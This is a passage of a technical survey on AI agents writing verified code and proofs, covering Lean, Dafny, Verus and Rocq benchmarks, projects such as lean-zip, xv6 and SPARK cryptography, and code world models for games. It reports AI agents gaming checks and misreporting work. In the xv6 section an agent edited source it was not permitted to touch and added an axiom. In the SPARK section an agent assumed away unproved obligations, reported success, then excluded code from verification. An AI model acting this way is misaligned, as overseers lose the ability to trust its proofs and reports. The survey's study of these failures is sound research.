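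The hardest of these tasks involve arithmetic on the very large numbers used in cryptography. GPT-5.4 had solved 20 of the 62 after 20 calls, 42 after 30, and 54 after 50. Yao suggests the model keeps working on its first strategy for a long time before trying a better one. If so, evaluations that stop after five attempts can badly underestimate what a model can do.

Yao calls the benchmark effectively saturated. That is fair for the 423 Lean tasks the thesis covers, but the thesis does not cover the other Lean tasks or the Dafny and Verus tasks.

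### Why success differs by language

The gap between 82 percent in Dafny and 27 percent in Lean exists partly because the tasks were not equally hard. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a task in one language might require only a simple check that a program stays within an array's bounds, while a task in another requires a proof that the whole program is correct. For *AlgoVeri*, experts wrote matching specifications of 77 textbook algorithms in all three languages.

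| Model | Repair rounds | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 40% | 25% | 8% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 8 | 43% | 12% | 12% |

A real gap remains, and the errors that Gemini made suggest why.

- **Dafny** has whole numbers of unlimited size and manages memory itself, and its solver finds most of the proof. Gemini fixed its syntax within a few rounds and spent the rest on the logic.
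- **Verus** works on real Rust code, so the model has to deal with numbers that can overflow and with Rust's strict rules about which part of a program may use a piece of memory. It must also follow Verus's own syntax. Gemini was still making syntax and type errors in the last rounds.
- **Lean** requires the model to find the proof steps itself. Gemini often cited lemmas that do not exist, and it misapplied some that do.

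Yao's result fits this explanation, since a search tool lets the model look up a lemma instead of guessing its name. Bursuc and colleagues add that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics and seen few proofs about programs. Both problems are fixable, so the low Lean scores of 2025 poorly predicted what models would soon do with better tools.

Proof assistants also have an advantage for AI agents, because they display exactly what remains to be proved. When Dafny's solver runs out of time, the model gets much less information about what to change. *Trustworthy Software Project Generation* (2026) compares Dafny with the proof assistant Rocq on one project, an interpreter for 47 basic instructions of the RISC-V processor design. An agent given 30 minutes with each language finished and proved the Rocq version, but solver timeouts delayed the Dafny version. A single project is weak evidence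 for a general ranking, but it shows that Dafny's automation doesn't always help.

Rocq has long been used for large verification projects, including a C compiler, so it supplies many realistic proofs to practise on. Systems built specially for Rocq proved about a quarter to a half of their test theorems, according to a table in *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). Coding agents have since done better. *RAIN* (2026) describes a lightweight agent that proved over 90 percent of the theorems it attempted from Parcas, a collection of Rocq code. Parcas appeared after the agent's language model was released, so the model is unlikely to have memorised the proofs. The older systems were tested on different theorems, so the comparison shows that results have improved but not by how much.

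### VERINA

Lean cannot judge whether a specification matches an English description, so each benchmark that asks for specifications needs its own way of judging them.

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, wrote 189 Lean tasks, each with a detailed description, reference code, a reference specification and tests. At least two of them reviewed every task by hand. They compare a model's specification with the reference in two directions. For the part about outputs, they define the following terms:

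- It is sound if, for every valid input, it accepts only outputs that the reference accepts.
- It is complete if, for every valid input, it accepts all the outputs that the reference accepts.

The weakened specification of the largest element is complete but not sound, because for the array [3, 9, 4] it accepts the correct answer, 9, and also accepts 10.

An AI prover first tries to prove both properties. When it fails, as it often does, the evaluation uses tests instead, some with deliberately wrong answers. A test that paired [3, 9, 4] with the output 10 would expose the weak specification. The median VERINA task has 5 tests with valid answers and 12 with invalid inputs or wrong answers. A specification can pass them all and still be wrong in a case they don't cover.

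In a single attempt, OpenAI's o3, the best general model of early 2025, wrote correct code for 72.6 percent of the tasks and a sound and complete specification for 52.3 percent, but completed only 4.9 percent of the proofs. With 64 rounds of feedback from Lean, the best system completed 20.1 percent of the proofs. At least by VERINA's tests, writing specifications was much easier than writing proofs.

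VERINA's proofs were hard at first, but scores on them soon approached the maximum. Zhao and colleagues cite a claim by Harmonic that its Aristotle system had completed 96.8 percent of the proofs, and Yao found that GPT-5.4 could write both code and proof for 96.3 percent of the specifications. These scores don't measure how well the systems write specifications, because both received the reference versions. Harmonic also reported errors in about 10 percent of the reference specifications, despite the manual reviews and tests.

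### CLEVER and its flawed references

CLEVER, which Thakur and colleagues released in 2025, uses a stricter test. Its 161 tasks come from HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises. The model must write a Lean specification from the English description and prove it logically equivalent to a hidden, human-written reference. It must also write a program and prove that the program satisfies the reference. The best systems in the original paper completed every step for one of the 161 tasks.

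In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) reran the CLEVER benchmark with three coding agents, and the best completed the full sequence for 59 tasks. They investigated the failures and found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. An earlier study that tested the specifications automatically had flagged only 18.

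In 48 of the 80 cases, the mistake was a slip in writing Lean. The most common slip was to write "and" where the meaning required "if … then". For example, a specification might be meant to say that if a list is nonempty, the result is its largest element. With "and", it says that the list is nonempty and the result is its largest element, which no program can satisfy when the list is empty. Most of the other errors were misreadings of the English. Four of the 161 tasks were also impossible to complete because of faults in the parts the benchmark supplies. Two of these depend on open problems in mathematics, one of which is the Collatz conjecture.

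Sosso and colleagues also report results for only the tasks with sound references. All three agents attempted both parts, so these figures allow a direct comparison of specifying with proving.

| Result on tasks with a sound reference | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote a defensible specification | 77 of 80 | 73 of 80 | 63 of 80 |
| Proved its specification equivalent to the reference | 61 of 80 | 58 of 80 | 44 of 80 |
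| Wrote a program and proved that it meets the reference | 70 of 78 | 72 of 78 | 53 of 78 |

The first two rows count the better of two runs and the third counts a single run, so the comparison slightly favours writing specifications over proving. Even so, the two strongest agents proved programs correct about 90 percent of the time and matched the reference specification only about 75 percent of the time. Ye and colleagues found the reverse a year earlier.

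The agent most often missed a match because the English left a choice open, such as what the program should do with an unusual input, and the agent chose differently from the person who wrote the reference. Lack of skill in Lean was rarely the cause. Sosso and colleagues took 105 tasks that Claude had failed to match when given the more detailed of their first two prompts, and asked it to list every reasonable reading of each. Claude wrote 290 specifications, and 15 of them matched.

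The word "defensible" in the first row needs some caution because the agent that attempted the equivalence proof also decided whether a mismatch was an error or a reasonable difference in reading. The researchers inspected Claude's verdicts and found them reliable, but an agent that misreads the English may also misjudge its own reading. If the row is roughly right, the agents write sensible specifications for short exercises, and the hard part is learning which sensible version the user wants.

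CLEVER's proving scores therefore no longer distinguish the best agents from one another, and its specification scores will remain hard to interpret until the next release corrects the reference specifications. The audit also shows that a successful proof is a poor test of a specification, since Claude wrote programs and proved them correct against 34 of the flawed references. The equivalence test is flawed too, because it counts any two specifications that no program can satisfy as equivalent.

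### VerifyThisBench

*VerifyThisBench* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark, with 154 tasks drawn from 41 challenges in VerifyThis, an annual contest in which human experts have 90 minutes per challenge. The model is given each task in English and must write the specification, program and proof for one of seven verification tools, including Dafny and Verus. The best model, o3-mini, passed 3.6 percent of tasks on the first attempt and 9.4 percent after four rounds of feedback. On an easier version, with 481 tasks that supplied part of a solution, the best score was 16 percent.

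Even these low figures may overstate how often the models succeeded. The benchmark has no reference specifications, so a program passed if the tool verified it against the model's own specification, which could be trivial. Deng and colleagues also asked each model whether its answer fitted the task, but a model that misunderstood the task could easily approve its own mistake. They tested only models from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to what agents could do in late 2026.

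### What a pass leaves out

Translation also introduces errors. Bursuc and colleagues used a language model to compare each translated specification with its source and checked a sample by hand. They then inspected five successful solutions for each language and source. About 9 percent of the specifications were too weak, and another 15 percent were poor translations. If the sample is typical, nearly a quarter of the successful solutions proved something other than what the original task was meant to require.

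Zhao and colleagues had experts write the specifications. For some of the hardest ones, they also proved that each clause was free of contradictions and showed that removing any clause would allow unwanted behaviour. Both checks are useful for anyone who writes specifications. For example, removing the second `ensures` line from the largest-element example would show what that line prevents.

A specification can also describe the correct results but omit other requirements, such as limits on time and memory. Breen and colleagues translated 250 programming-contest problems into Dafny, and their agent wrote verified programs for 56.4 percent of them, compared with 11.6 percent for GPT-5.5 in a single try. They then ran the verified programs for the easy and medium problems on the original contest tests, which enforce such limits.

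| Problems | Verified | Passed the contest tests | Ran out of time or memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 75 | 32 | 43 |
| 100 medium | 52 | 6 | 46 |

Many verified programs failed because they were too slow, but none failed because of a wrong answer. The slowness came partly from Dafny's translation into Python and partly from specifications that did not mention speed, since slow methods are often easier to prove correct. Similarly, when Zhao and colleagues asked for a particular algorithm, a model sometimes verified a simpler one. Excluding these substitutions and outright cheating lowered Gemini's success rate in Dafny from 56 percent to the 40 percent in their main results.

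Contamination is harder to measure. Models have probably seen many of these exercises, since DafnyBench draws on public code and HumanEval dates from 2021. Ye and colleagues acknowledge the same risk for VERINA, whose tasks have new Lean code but familiar subjects. Seeing a Python solution in training helps a model write the program but gives it little of the proof, so contamination alone is unlikely to explain the rise in proof scores. The high success rate on the new Rocq code is also evidence against that explanation.

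Finally, most of the programs are very short. The median reference solution in VERINA has 9 lines and the longest has 38, and models can typically solve the vericoding tasks in under 100 lines. Success on the vericoding tasks also fell as solutions grew longer. Length is only part of the difficulty. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a red-black tree, which rearranges itself after each insertion to stay balanced. Proving that one rearrangement keeps neighbouring items in order is fairly easy, but proving that an insertion is correct requires showing that the whole tree stays balanced. On the hardest graph algorithms, which also depend on properties of the whole structure, success was close to zero in all three languages. Proving such a property requires finding an invariant that covers every state the program can reach, which is also the hard part of certifying a complicated controller.

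## Verified software built outside benchmarks

Most benchmark programs are short, and nobody uses them afterwards. Since 2025, people have also used AI agents to verify practical software, such as programs that compress files, encrypt messages or run a computer. Accounts of these projects describe how much work people still had to do, and several report faults found after the proofs were complete.

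### lean-zip

zlib is a widely used compression library written in C. In early 2026, Kim Morrison of the non-profit that develops Lean had Claude convert it to Lean, and the result is called lean-zip. de Moura (2026), in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*, describes four steps. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the compression format, confirmed that it passed zlib's existing tests, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The fourth step, a faster version with a proof that it behaves like the readable one, was still unfinished in February. De Moura reports that Claude needed minimal human guidance and no special tools.

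The main theorem is that compressing data and then decompressing the result returns the original data, at every compression level, for any input smaller than 1 gigabyte. The size limit comes from Claude's proof rather than from compression itself. The proof relied on a fixed budget of steps, known as fuel, and Claude chose a limit for which the budget was large enough. In a version on Lean's slides from June, the caller sets the limit.

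A program that "compressed" data by returning it unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so the evidence that lean-zip follows the real format comes from the zlib tests. The theorem also covers only files that lean-zip's own compressor produced, and an attacker would send files made some other way.

Senjak (2018) had already used Coq in a doctoral thesis to prove that a compressor for Deflate, the method at the core of zlib, is the inverse of its decompressor. The 2026 work was new in showing that a general-purpose model could write such a proof.

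### Two defects outside the proof

In April 2026, an outsider tested lean-zip and described the results in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The tester removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional link to the original C library, then asked a Claude agent to look for bugs. Without the theorems, the agent had no reason to assume the code was correct and give up early.

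The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. A fuzzer feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to find crashes. The fuzzers ran lean-zip 105,823,818 times in total, while other tools checked for memory errors such as reading past the end of an array. The search found four crashing inputs and two defects.

| Part of the software | Status | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | Proved | No memory errors |
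| Archive reader, which unpacks ZIP files | No theorems | A tiny file can crash the program |
| Lean runtime, written in C++ | Assumed correct | A buffer overflow |

The defect in lean-zip's archive reader was a missing size check. A ZIP file records the size of each compressed item, and lean-zip requested that much memory without comparing the number with the size of the file. A 156-byte file with a recorded compressed size of several exabytes therefore made the program run out of memory and stop. The ordinary unzip program makes the comparison and handles such a file without trouble.

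The runtime, which manages memory for every compiled Lean program, reserves n + 24 bytes to store n bytes. It holds sizes as 64-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the runtime therefore reserves only 23 bytes, then tries to read the whole file into them. The bug affected every version of Lean up to that time. The tester reported it, and a fix was awaiting approval when the post appeared.

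Both attacks used the same unchecked number in the ZIP file. If someone had tried to prove that the archive reader never requests more bytes than the file contains, the proof would have failed and revealed the missing check. Adding the check would also have prevented this number from triggering the runtime bug, although other Lean programs would still have been vulnerable to it.

The clean result for the proved code is encouraging, but it is only indirect evidence about the proof, because the fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, and Lean prevents most memory errors even in code without theorems. The post also cites a closer precedent. In 2011, Yang and colleagues tested CompCert, a C compiler that experts had verified in Rocq, and found bugs in its unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes.

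### Galois's trial

An earlier trial, in 2025, went less smoothly. A researcher at the formal methods company Galois asked the coding agent Claude Code to formalise a 2009 paper the researcher had co-written, which presents a logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent had written 2,535 lines of Lean, 1,232 of them proof, and was about halfway through its plan. The researcher acted as project manager and wrote almost no Lean, but thought doing the work by hand would have been faster.

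The agent occasionally completed a large task at the first attempt, but more often it needed a few rounds of correction. It tended to get stuck when a change to a central definition affected everything built on it. The mistakes that took the most effort to fix were rare misunderstandings that produced no error message. The agent wrote its misunderstanding into the comments and later treated them as correct, and the researcher had to work out what had happened.

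Lean had checked the theorems, but more than half of the code was definitions. The researcher trusted these less than definitions written by an expert and thought auditing them would be hard work.

### The xv6 operating system

A year later, agents were working on much larger systems, but people still had to catch some of the same mistakes. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) describe verifying xv6, a small Unix-like system that students extend in lab exercises. Its kernel, the part that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. Agents running Claude Code wrote most of the proof, about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, in 102 days.

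The main theorem is about the characters that pass through the computer's text console. If a user types `echo hello world`, the computer may print only `hello world` or one of a list of error messages. This holds for every possible timing of eight processor cores, interrupts and power failures. A kernel that corrupted memory or lost files could not satisfy the theorem, so one short statement covers much of the system. The theorem applies to the finished machine code, so nobody has to trust the C compiler.

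The theorem would also hold for a computer that never printed anything. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran xv6 in an emulator to confirm that it does produce output, but they have not proved that programs keep making progress. They also have not proved that one program cannot learn another's data.

The researchers planned the proof and designed many of its intermediate definitions. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. The agents worked well once a function had a clear specification but were poor at inventing useful abstractions. They specified the file system in terms of the raw contents of disk blocks until the researchers made them define files and directories. Three parts of the project succeeded only on the third design.

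To create a file, xv6 picks an unused inode, the record that describes a file on disk. An agent had to prove that no other process could interfere with the inode at that moment, which was false. The agent couldn't prove it, so it changed the kernel's source code on one attempt and added an axiom on another. The researchers noticed the source change because the agent had no permission to alter the official source, and an automatic report of the axioms revealed the added one.

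The proof had been impossible because xv6 contained a bug that the agent had not spotted. When deleting a file, the kernel marked the inode as free slightly before releasing its own reference to it, so another process could claim the inode in between. The project found ten bugs in the kernel, including this one.

The axiom report could not show that a theorem was weak. An early version of the theorem about crashes assumed that the computer always restarts with a new disk, so it did not cover files that survive a crash. An agent had recorded this as one item in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether every part of the project was finished, expecting a yes.

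### A world model for a computer

The xv6 proof also needs a description of the hardware, which serves the same purpose as the tank's update rule. For the processor, the researchers used the model adopted by RISC-V International, the body responsible for that processor design. They added their own model of memory, devices and power failures.

To test the combined model, the researchers ran short programs on an emulator, a physical circuit board and a simulated chip. Each program left its results in a small area of memory, and the researchers proved that the model could produce the same results. This is evidence that the model over-approximates the real machine, meaning that it allows every behavior the machine can show. However, the tests can miss a gap in the model if none of the programs triggers it.

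The official processor model contained a mistake. Processors keep tables that record which memory each program may use. In the model, one core could delete an entry and another could restore it while updating a status bit. The researchers found this because they could not complete part of the proof, and the model's developers agreed that it was a bug.

That error made the modelled hardware behave worse than it should, which obstructed the proof. An error in the other direction, like the tank's low inflow limit, would not have done so.

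### Cryptography and secure communication

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes an even larger body of code, but with weaker theorems for most of it. The code includes encryption algorithms, tools for secure connections and a messaging client. Agents wrote all but about 1,800 of its 77,700 lines. They used SPARK, a language whose program verifier works much like Dafny's, and the verifier proved all 49,280 proof obligations. A human supervisor gave general direction and reviewed the specifications, but wrote no code or proofs for the agents.

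For the standard hash functions, the AES cipher and one key-exchange method, the proofs show that the code computes the right function. For the communication protocols and the newer algorithms meant to resist quantum computers, the proofs only rule out faults such as overflows and reads beyond the end of an array, so the code could still compute the wrong thing.

In two cases it did:

- **SSH**, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, derives its encryption keys from several values in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them. Every proof succeeded and the initial handshake worked, but the first encrypted message failed when Philipp tested the code against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.
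- **FrodoKEM**, one of the quantum-resistant methods, comes in several sizes. The agent wrote an encoding step that was right only for the smallest. The official test values for that size passed, and those for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

De Moura argues that tests miss an error if they share a wrong assumption with the code, whereas proving makes assumptions explicit. Philipp's cases qualify this. No specification included the order of the SSH values, so no proof depended on it, and a test against OpenSSH found the mistake because other people had written OpenSSH.

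De Moura's claim that "a proof cannot be gamed" is true of a complete proof of a fixed statement, but Philipp's agent found ways around the verifier. When it could not prove some obligations, it told SPARK to assume them and reported success. After Philipp forbade this, it excluded parts of the code from verification. Banning all exclusions would not work, because code that uses the network has to stay outside the proof.

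SPARK's proofs apply to source code, so users also have to trust the ordinary compiler. The same is true of verified Rust, according to notes on a talk published as *PAgE 2026 Keynote* (2026).

Agents have also written protocol code with stronger proofs in F*, another language designed for verified programming. *Stateful Services*, from the F* project, describes a client and server for TLS 1.3, which protects web traffic, with nearly 150,000 lines of code and correctness proofs. In Microsoft Research's *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* (2026), agents wrote more than 100,000 lines in F* and its extension Pulse for about 50 textbook data structures and algorithms. This took a few weeks, and the researcher in charge wrote none of the lines.

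### Cost compared with proofs by hand

Such projects used to take experts years. According to *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (2025), verifying seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 22 person-years, and the proofs for CompCert took 6. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) cites the seL4 team's finding that the proofs took about ten times as long as designing and writing the kernel.

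| Software | Who wrote the proofs | Time | Lines of proof per line of program |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 kernel | People | 22 person-years | More than 20 |
| CompCert compiler | People | 6 person-years | 8 |
| xv6 kernel | Agents, directed by two researchers | 102 days | About 240 |

CompCert's figures come to about 6 lines of verified program per person per day, counting weekends. For xv6 the figure is about 33, even if both researchers worked on nothing else for all 102 days. The two programs differ too much for an exact comparison. The seL4 project also proved properties that the xv6 project has not attempted. *PROMISE* (2026), which uses the seL4 proofs to test an automatic prover, notes that they include results about access control and information flow.

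The last column shows that a proof's length is no longer a good measure of the work it takes. The xv6 agents wrote out many steps that a person would have left to a general-purpose tactic, partly because the longer versions check faster. Long proofs also used to take a lot of work to maintain. Every change to xv6 alters its machine code and breaks proofs throughout the project, but an agent could repair them all within several hours.

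Two smaller comparisons involve closely matched work. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that its author used Claude to produce a 7,800-line proof for the CertiRocq compiler in about 96 hours, after spending several months on a similar proof by hand. Philipp estimates that a junior developer needed six weeks to write a version of FrodoKEM comparable to the one that took about six hours of supervision. That is a fortyfold reduction in working time, or about twentyfold after allowing for review and preparation, though Philipp warns that one comparison is only illustrative.

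Small proofs now cost very little. ImperialViolet describes a Lean decoder for Zstandard, a newer compression format. The format's official description gives three sample tables for testing one part of a decoder, while a language model proved four properties of every table that this part can build. The proof took about 20 minutes and used a fraction of a $20 monthly subscription. The model had to rewrite some of the program to make the proof easier, and the decoder runs ten times slower than the standard one.

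### What single projects can establish

A single success shows that agents can verify a kernel or a compression library. A detailed report also shows what the proof does not cover, which is often the most useful information for anyone who plans to run the software. Such reports cannot be used to estimate a success rate, because people seldom write about projects they abandoned. Philipp reports that the agents finished every module they attempted, but companies choose projects they expect to work.

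A few failures have been published. ImperialViolet's author also tried to prove that fast assembly code matched Lean functions, but neither the author nor several language models got beyond tiny examples. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) shows a theorem from seL4 that language models could not prove, even after several rounds of error messages. Measuring how often agents succeed requires a fixed set of tasks. *Vero* (2026) provides a set of whole software projects and counts a project as solved only if the agent proves every specification in it.

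All the programs described here are also easier to specify than a chemical plant, because their specifications are about data. Published standards define the zlib format and the SSH protocol, and the xv6 theorem is about characters on a console. As a further shortcut, De Moura suggests writing a slow program that is obviously correct and proving that the fast one gives the same results. This works only if a program can compute the desired result.

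A proof about a program's inputs and outputs does not cover how long it takes to run. An encryption program can produce the right output every time and still reveal its secret key through small differences in timing, so Philipp used separate tools to check for this. Effects on the physical world are even further removed from the program's inputs and outputs. An engineer can specify that the tank's controller sends the command "open" whenever the measured level is above 6, and an agent can prove that it does. Whether the tank then stays below 10 depends on the sensor, the valve and the weather.

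## Experiments in which AI writes explicit world models

The xv6 researchers could start from an official model of their processor. Most environments have no such model, and since 2024 several groups have tested whether language models can write one. The language model receives recorded observations, a description of the rules, or both, and must write an explicit, human-readable model, usually a program, that predicts the result of each action. Nearly all the environments so far have been games.

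### Programs and neural networks as predictors

Most learned world models are neural networks, black-box simulators that an auditor cannot inspect. *PoE-World* (Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues, 2025) mentions one called Diamond, which trained on almost 100 hours of play and still produced scenes in which the player walked through a wall. If a program made that mistake, a reader could look for the code that handles walls and correct it.

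Programs also run quickly. In *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models*, Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) found that their programs made predictions at least ten thousand times faster than a language model asked to predict directly. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) adds that code gives exactly reproducible results and allows formal verification, the main attraction for anyone who wants a safety proof.

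Such a program is usually called a code world model. Confusingly, Meta gave the same name to the 32-billion-parameter neural network described in *CWM* (2025), which is an opaque predictor trained on records of running code.

### A corridor with a locked door

In a toy example of the method, a player moves along a corridor of numbered squares, with a key on square 1 and a locked door between squares 2 and 3. The language model is given four recorded moves but is not told about the door. It proposes a program in which "right" always adds 1 to the player's square number. One of the recorded moves contradicts this program, so the model proposes another.

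| Before | Action | Recorded result | "Right" always works | A wall after square 2 | A door that needs the key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square 0, no key | Right | Square 1, no key | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Square 1, no key | Pick up | Square 1, key | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Square 2, no key | Right | Square 2, no key | Wrong | Correct | Correct |
| Square 2, key | Right | Square 3, key | Correct | Wrong | Correct |

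The second program repairs the reported mistake and introduces another, which is why the system has to check every revision against the whole history. The third program fits all the records:

```python
def step(square, has_key, action):
    if action == "right" and (square != 2 or has_key):
        square = square + 1
    if action == "pick up" and square == 1:
        has_key = True
    return square, has_key
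```

A planner can now try out thousands of action sequences inside the program before the player moves.

In *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, Tang, Key and Ellis (2024) ran a loop of this kind with GPT-4. In Minigrid, a collection of grid games, their agent first learned to walk to a goal, then extended its program to handle the keys and doors in the next game. It also learned Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, from its first 50 actions, with about $15 of language-model use. The program also worked on levels with more boxes. Conventional reinforcement learning needed more than a million steps for levels with two boxes.

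GPT-4's training data almost certainly included descriptions of Sokoban, which dates from 1982. The model still solved only about 15 percent of basic levels when it chose the moves itself, but that training probably helped it a great deal in writing the program. The 50 actions are therefore a poor guide to how fast a model could learn an unfamiliar world.

### Searching among programs and combining them

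Dainese and colleagues replaced the simple repair loop with Monte Carlo tree search, which works much like AlphaProof's search for proofs. Each node is a partly written program. The language model can continue the program, correct a wrong prediction or fix a crash, and the search favours branches whose programs predict more of the recorded transitions.

The evaluation covered 18 simulated control tasks and used two measures. Accuracy is the share of recorded outcomes that the program reproduces. The planning score measures how well a planner performs using the program, where 0 equals random actions and 1 equals planning with the true rules. GPT-4 Turbo was limited to ten calls per task.

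| Tasks | Accuracy | Planning score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate choices, such as left or right | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Continuous actions, such as forces on a robot's joints | 0.40 | 0.26 |

The accuracy figures come from the same transitions that the search used as feedback, so they are weak evidence of accuracy in new situations. The planning score was even lower, often because the programs were wrong about when a task ends. The recordings contained few endings, especially successful ones, so errors about endings barely lowered the accuracy but kept the planner from finding the reward. In a separate monster-fighting game, a program with 71 percent accuracy gave a planning score of 0.31. After more calls, the program's accuracy reached 100 percent and the planning score rose to 1.

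Piriyakulkij and colleagues avoid writing one large program. Their system, PoE-World, has a language model write hundreds of small ones, each about one regularity, such as "if the player touches a skull, the player dies". It turns each program's prediction into probabilities and multiplies them:

p(next) ∝ p₁(next)^θ₁ × p₂(next)^θ₂ × …

The system fits the weights θ to the recorded play. Suppose a program with weight 1 gives "moves left" a probability of 0.9 and "stays" 0.1, while a program with weight 2 gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Raising each probability to its program's weight and multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.2² = 0.036 for moving left and 0.1 × 0.8² = 0.064 for staying, which normalize to 36 percent and 64 percent. A program with a weight near zero has almost no influence, and the system deletes it.

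Piriyakulkij and colleagues tested PoE-World on two Atari games, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, starting from less than a minute of recorded play. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player must cross platforms and ladders to reach a key. They report that planning with the model succeeded in five of nine attempts, while a standard reinforcement-learning method had not scored after 20 million steps. In Pong, PoE-World lost by about 12 points on average, while the standard method eventually won by 17.

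The model for Montezuma's Revenge has more than 4,000 lines. A single program from WorldCoder had fewer than 100, but it let the player fly and included bullets that the game does not have. The longer model is better but much harder to audit, since a reader must consider how thousands of weighted lines interact. The longer model also depends on an object detector that turns the screen into a list of objects, which the researchers had to adjust by hand for each game.

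### Dice, cards and hidden hands

A Google DeepMind study adds games with chance and hidden information. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the written rules of ten board and card games and five recorded plays of each. Four of the games were new, so the model could not have memorised their code.

In the five games where players see everything, including backgammon and a new variant of chess, the programs were also accurate on new positions, and a planner using them played about as well as one using the true rules. The five card games were harder because the program also has to infer which hidden cards are consistent with what a player has seen. Four of the five card-game programs still predicted at least 98 percent of new transitions. The program for gin rummy, whose scoring has many stages, predicted only about three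 quarters after 500 calls to the language model.

In a stricter version of the experiment, the language model never saw the hidden information, even after a game had ended. For a bargaining game, the function that reconstructs hidden events then passed every training test but only 67 percent of the tests drawn from new games. The training tests did not reveal this weakness, which is a strong reason to test on new games as well.

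Planners using these programs matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine of the ten games when Gemini chose its own moves. The gin rummy result is weak evidence, because Gemini often forfeited by failing to make a valid move.

### Games without instructions

By 2026, agents were learning games without being told the rules. ARC-AGI-3 includes 25 public games on coloured grids, and the player must work out the goal and the effect of each action. The main score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number first-time human players needed. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a system in which GPT-5.5 maintained a Python model of each game. The system solved 15 games completely and scored 58 percent. The researchers had to close several leaks in earlier set-ups, because a coding agent with broad access to a computer might find information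 about a game without playing it.

Four months later, *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reported a score of 99.2 percent, with all 25 games solved. Its agent, running on Claude Fable 5, writes a program and replays the full history through it. The agent then uses the program to search for a plan, which it carries out one action at a time. If a result differs from the program's prediction, the agent discards the rest of the plan and revises the program. Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7 percent in an ordinary coding tool.

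*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) raises the reasonable possibility that a capable agent might do as well without a simulator, which takes effort to maintain and can mislead the agent if it is inaccurate. Zeng and colleagues tested this by removing one part of Schema at a time, using a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, on the ten longest games.

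| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 72.9% |
| Replay of history removed | 62.3% |
| Search inside the program removed | 59.2% |
| Notes in English instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Stopping at a wrong prediction removed | 52.4% |

The explicit program clearly helped, but stopping when a prediction was wrong mattered more. In one game, the agent assumed it could reuse refuelling stations that work only once. Without the stop, it took 42 more actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. These are the developers' own results on public games, and ten games are a small sample for ranking the components.

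Schema calls the replay step certification, but this means only that the program agrees with everything recorded so far, which is much weaker than a safety certificate. The agents also learn partly by failing. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules and limited lives, Schema with GPT-6 Astra solved 19 of 21 games at medium effort and lost 34 lives, compared with 96 for the basic set-up. Operators of a chemical plant could not learn this way, because losing even one plant would be unacceptable.

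### Simulated science

Scientific experiments are noisier than grid games, so *BoxingGym* (2025) provides ten simulated scientific domains in which the same experiment can give different results. In a psychology experiment, for example, hidden parameters describe how participants behave. The agent chooses a question, receives a partly random answer, and uses it to choose the next question.

In the BoxingGym benchmark, as *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes it, an agent can run up to ten experiments in a domain. The benchmark scores the agent's predictions on new cases, how informative its experiments were, and how well its explanation works for a novice. It compares each experiment with the best of 100 random ones, using the domain's true model to estimate how much each would reveal. *Model Discovery Agent* also measures prediction error against the average outcome with the noise removed,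 which again requires knowing the true model.

A world model can also use code for only the predictable part of a noisy world. *CASSANDRA* (2026) uses code for effects such as the passing of time or the payment of fixed salaries, and treats other changes as probabilistic. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) has 129 problems in which an agent explores a small grid world without any reward and must then deal with a changed version of it. This is a harder and more useful test than predicting another move in the unchanged world, though the researchers still decide what changes.

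The environments differ in size and noise, but all of them already existed as software, so their designers knew the rules.

| Work | Environment | Chance or hidden information | Information for the language model | Main score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues | Small grid puzzles | None | A goal in English and the agent's own moves | Success in the game |
| Dainese and colleagues | 18 control tasks | None | A description and about 10 runs of up to 100 steps | Recorded transitions reproduced, and planning |
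| Piriyakulkij and colleagues | 2 Atari games and altered versions | Some of both | Under 1,000 frames per game, as lists of objects | 1,000 random new frames, and game score |
| Lehrach and colleagues | 10 board and card games | Dice, cards and hidden hands | Written rules and 5 recorded plays | 10,000 new transitions, and matches |
| Zeng and colleagues | 25 games on 64 × 64 grids | No chance, some hidden state | Available actions only | Actions needed, compared with people |
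| *BoxingGym* | 10 simulated sciences | Noisy results and hidden parameters | Up to 10 chosen experiments | Predictions, experiments and explanation |

### Physics in Lean

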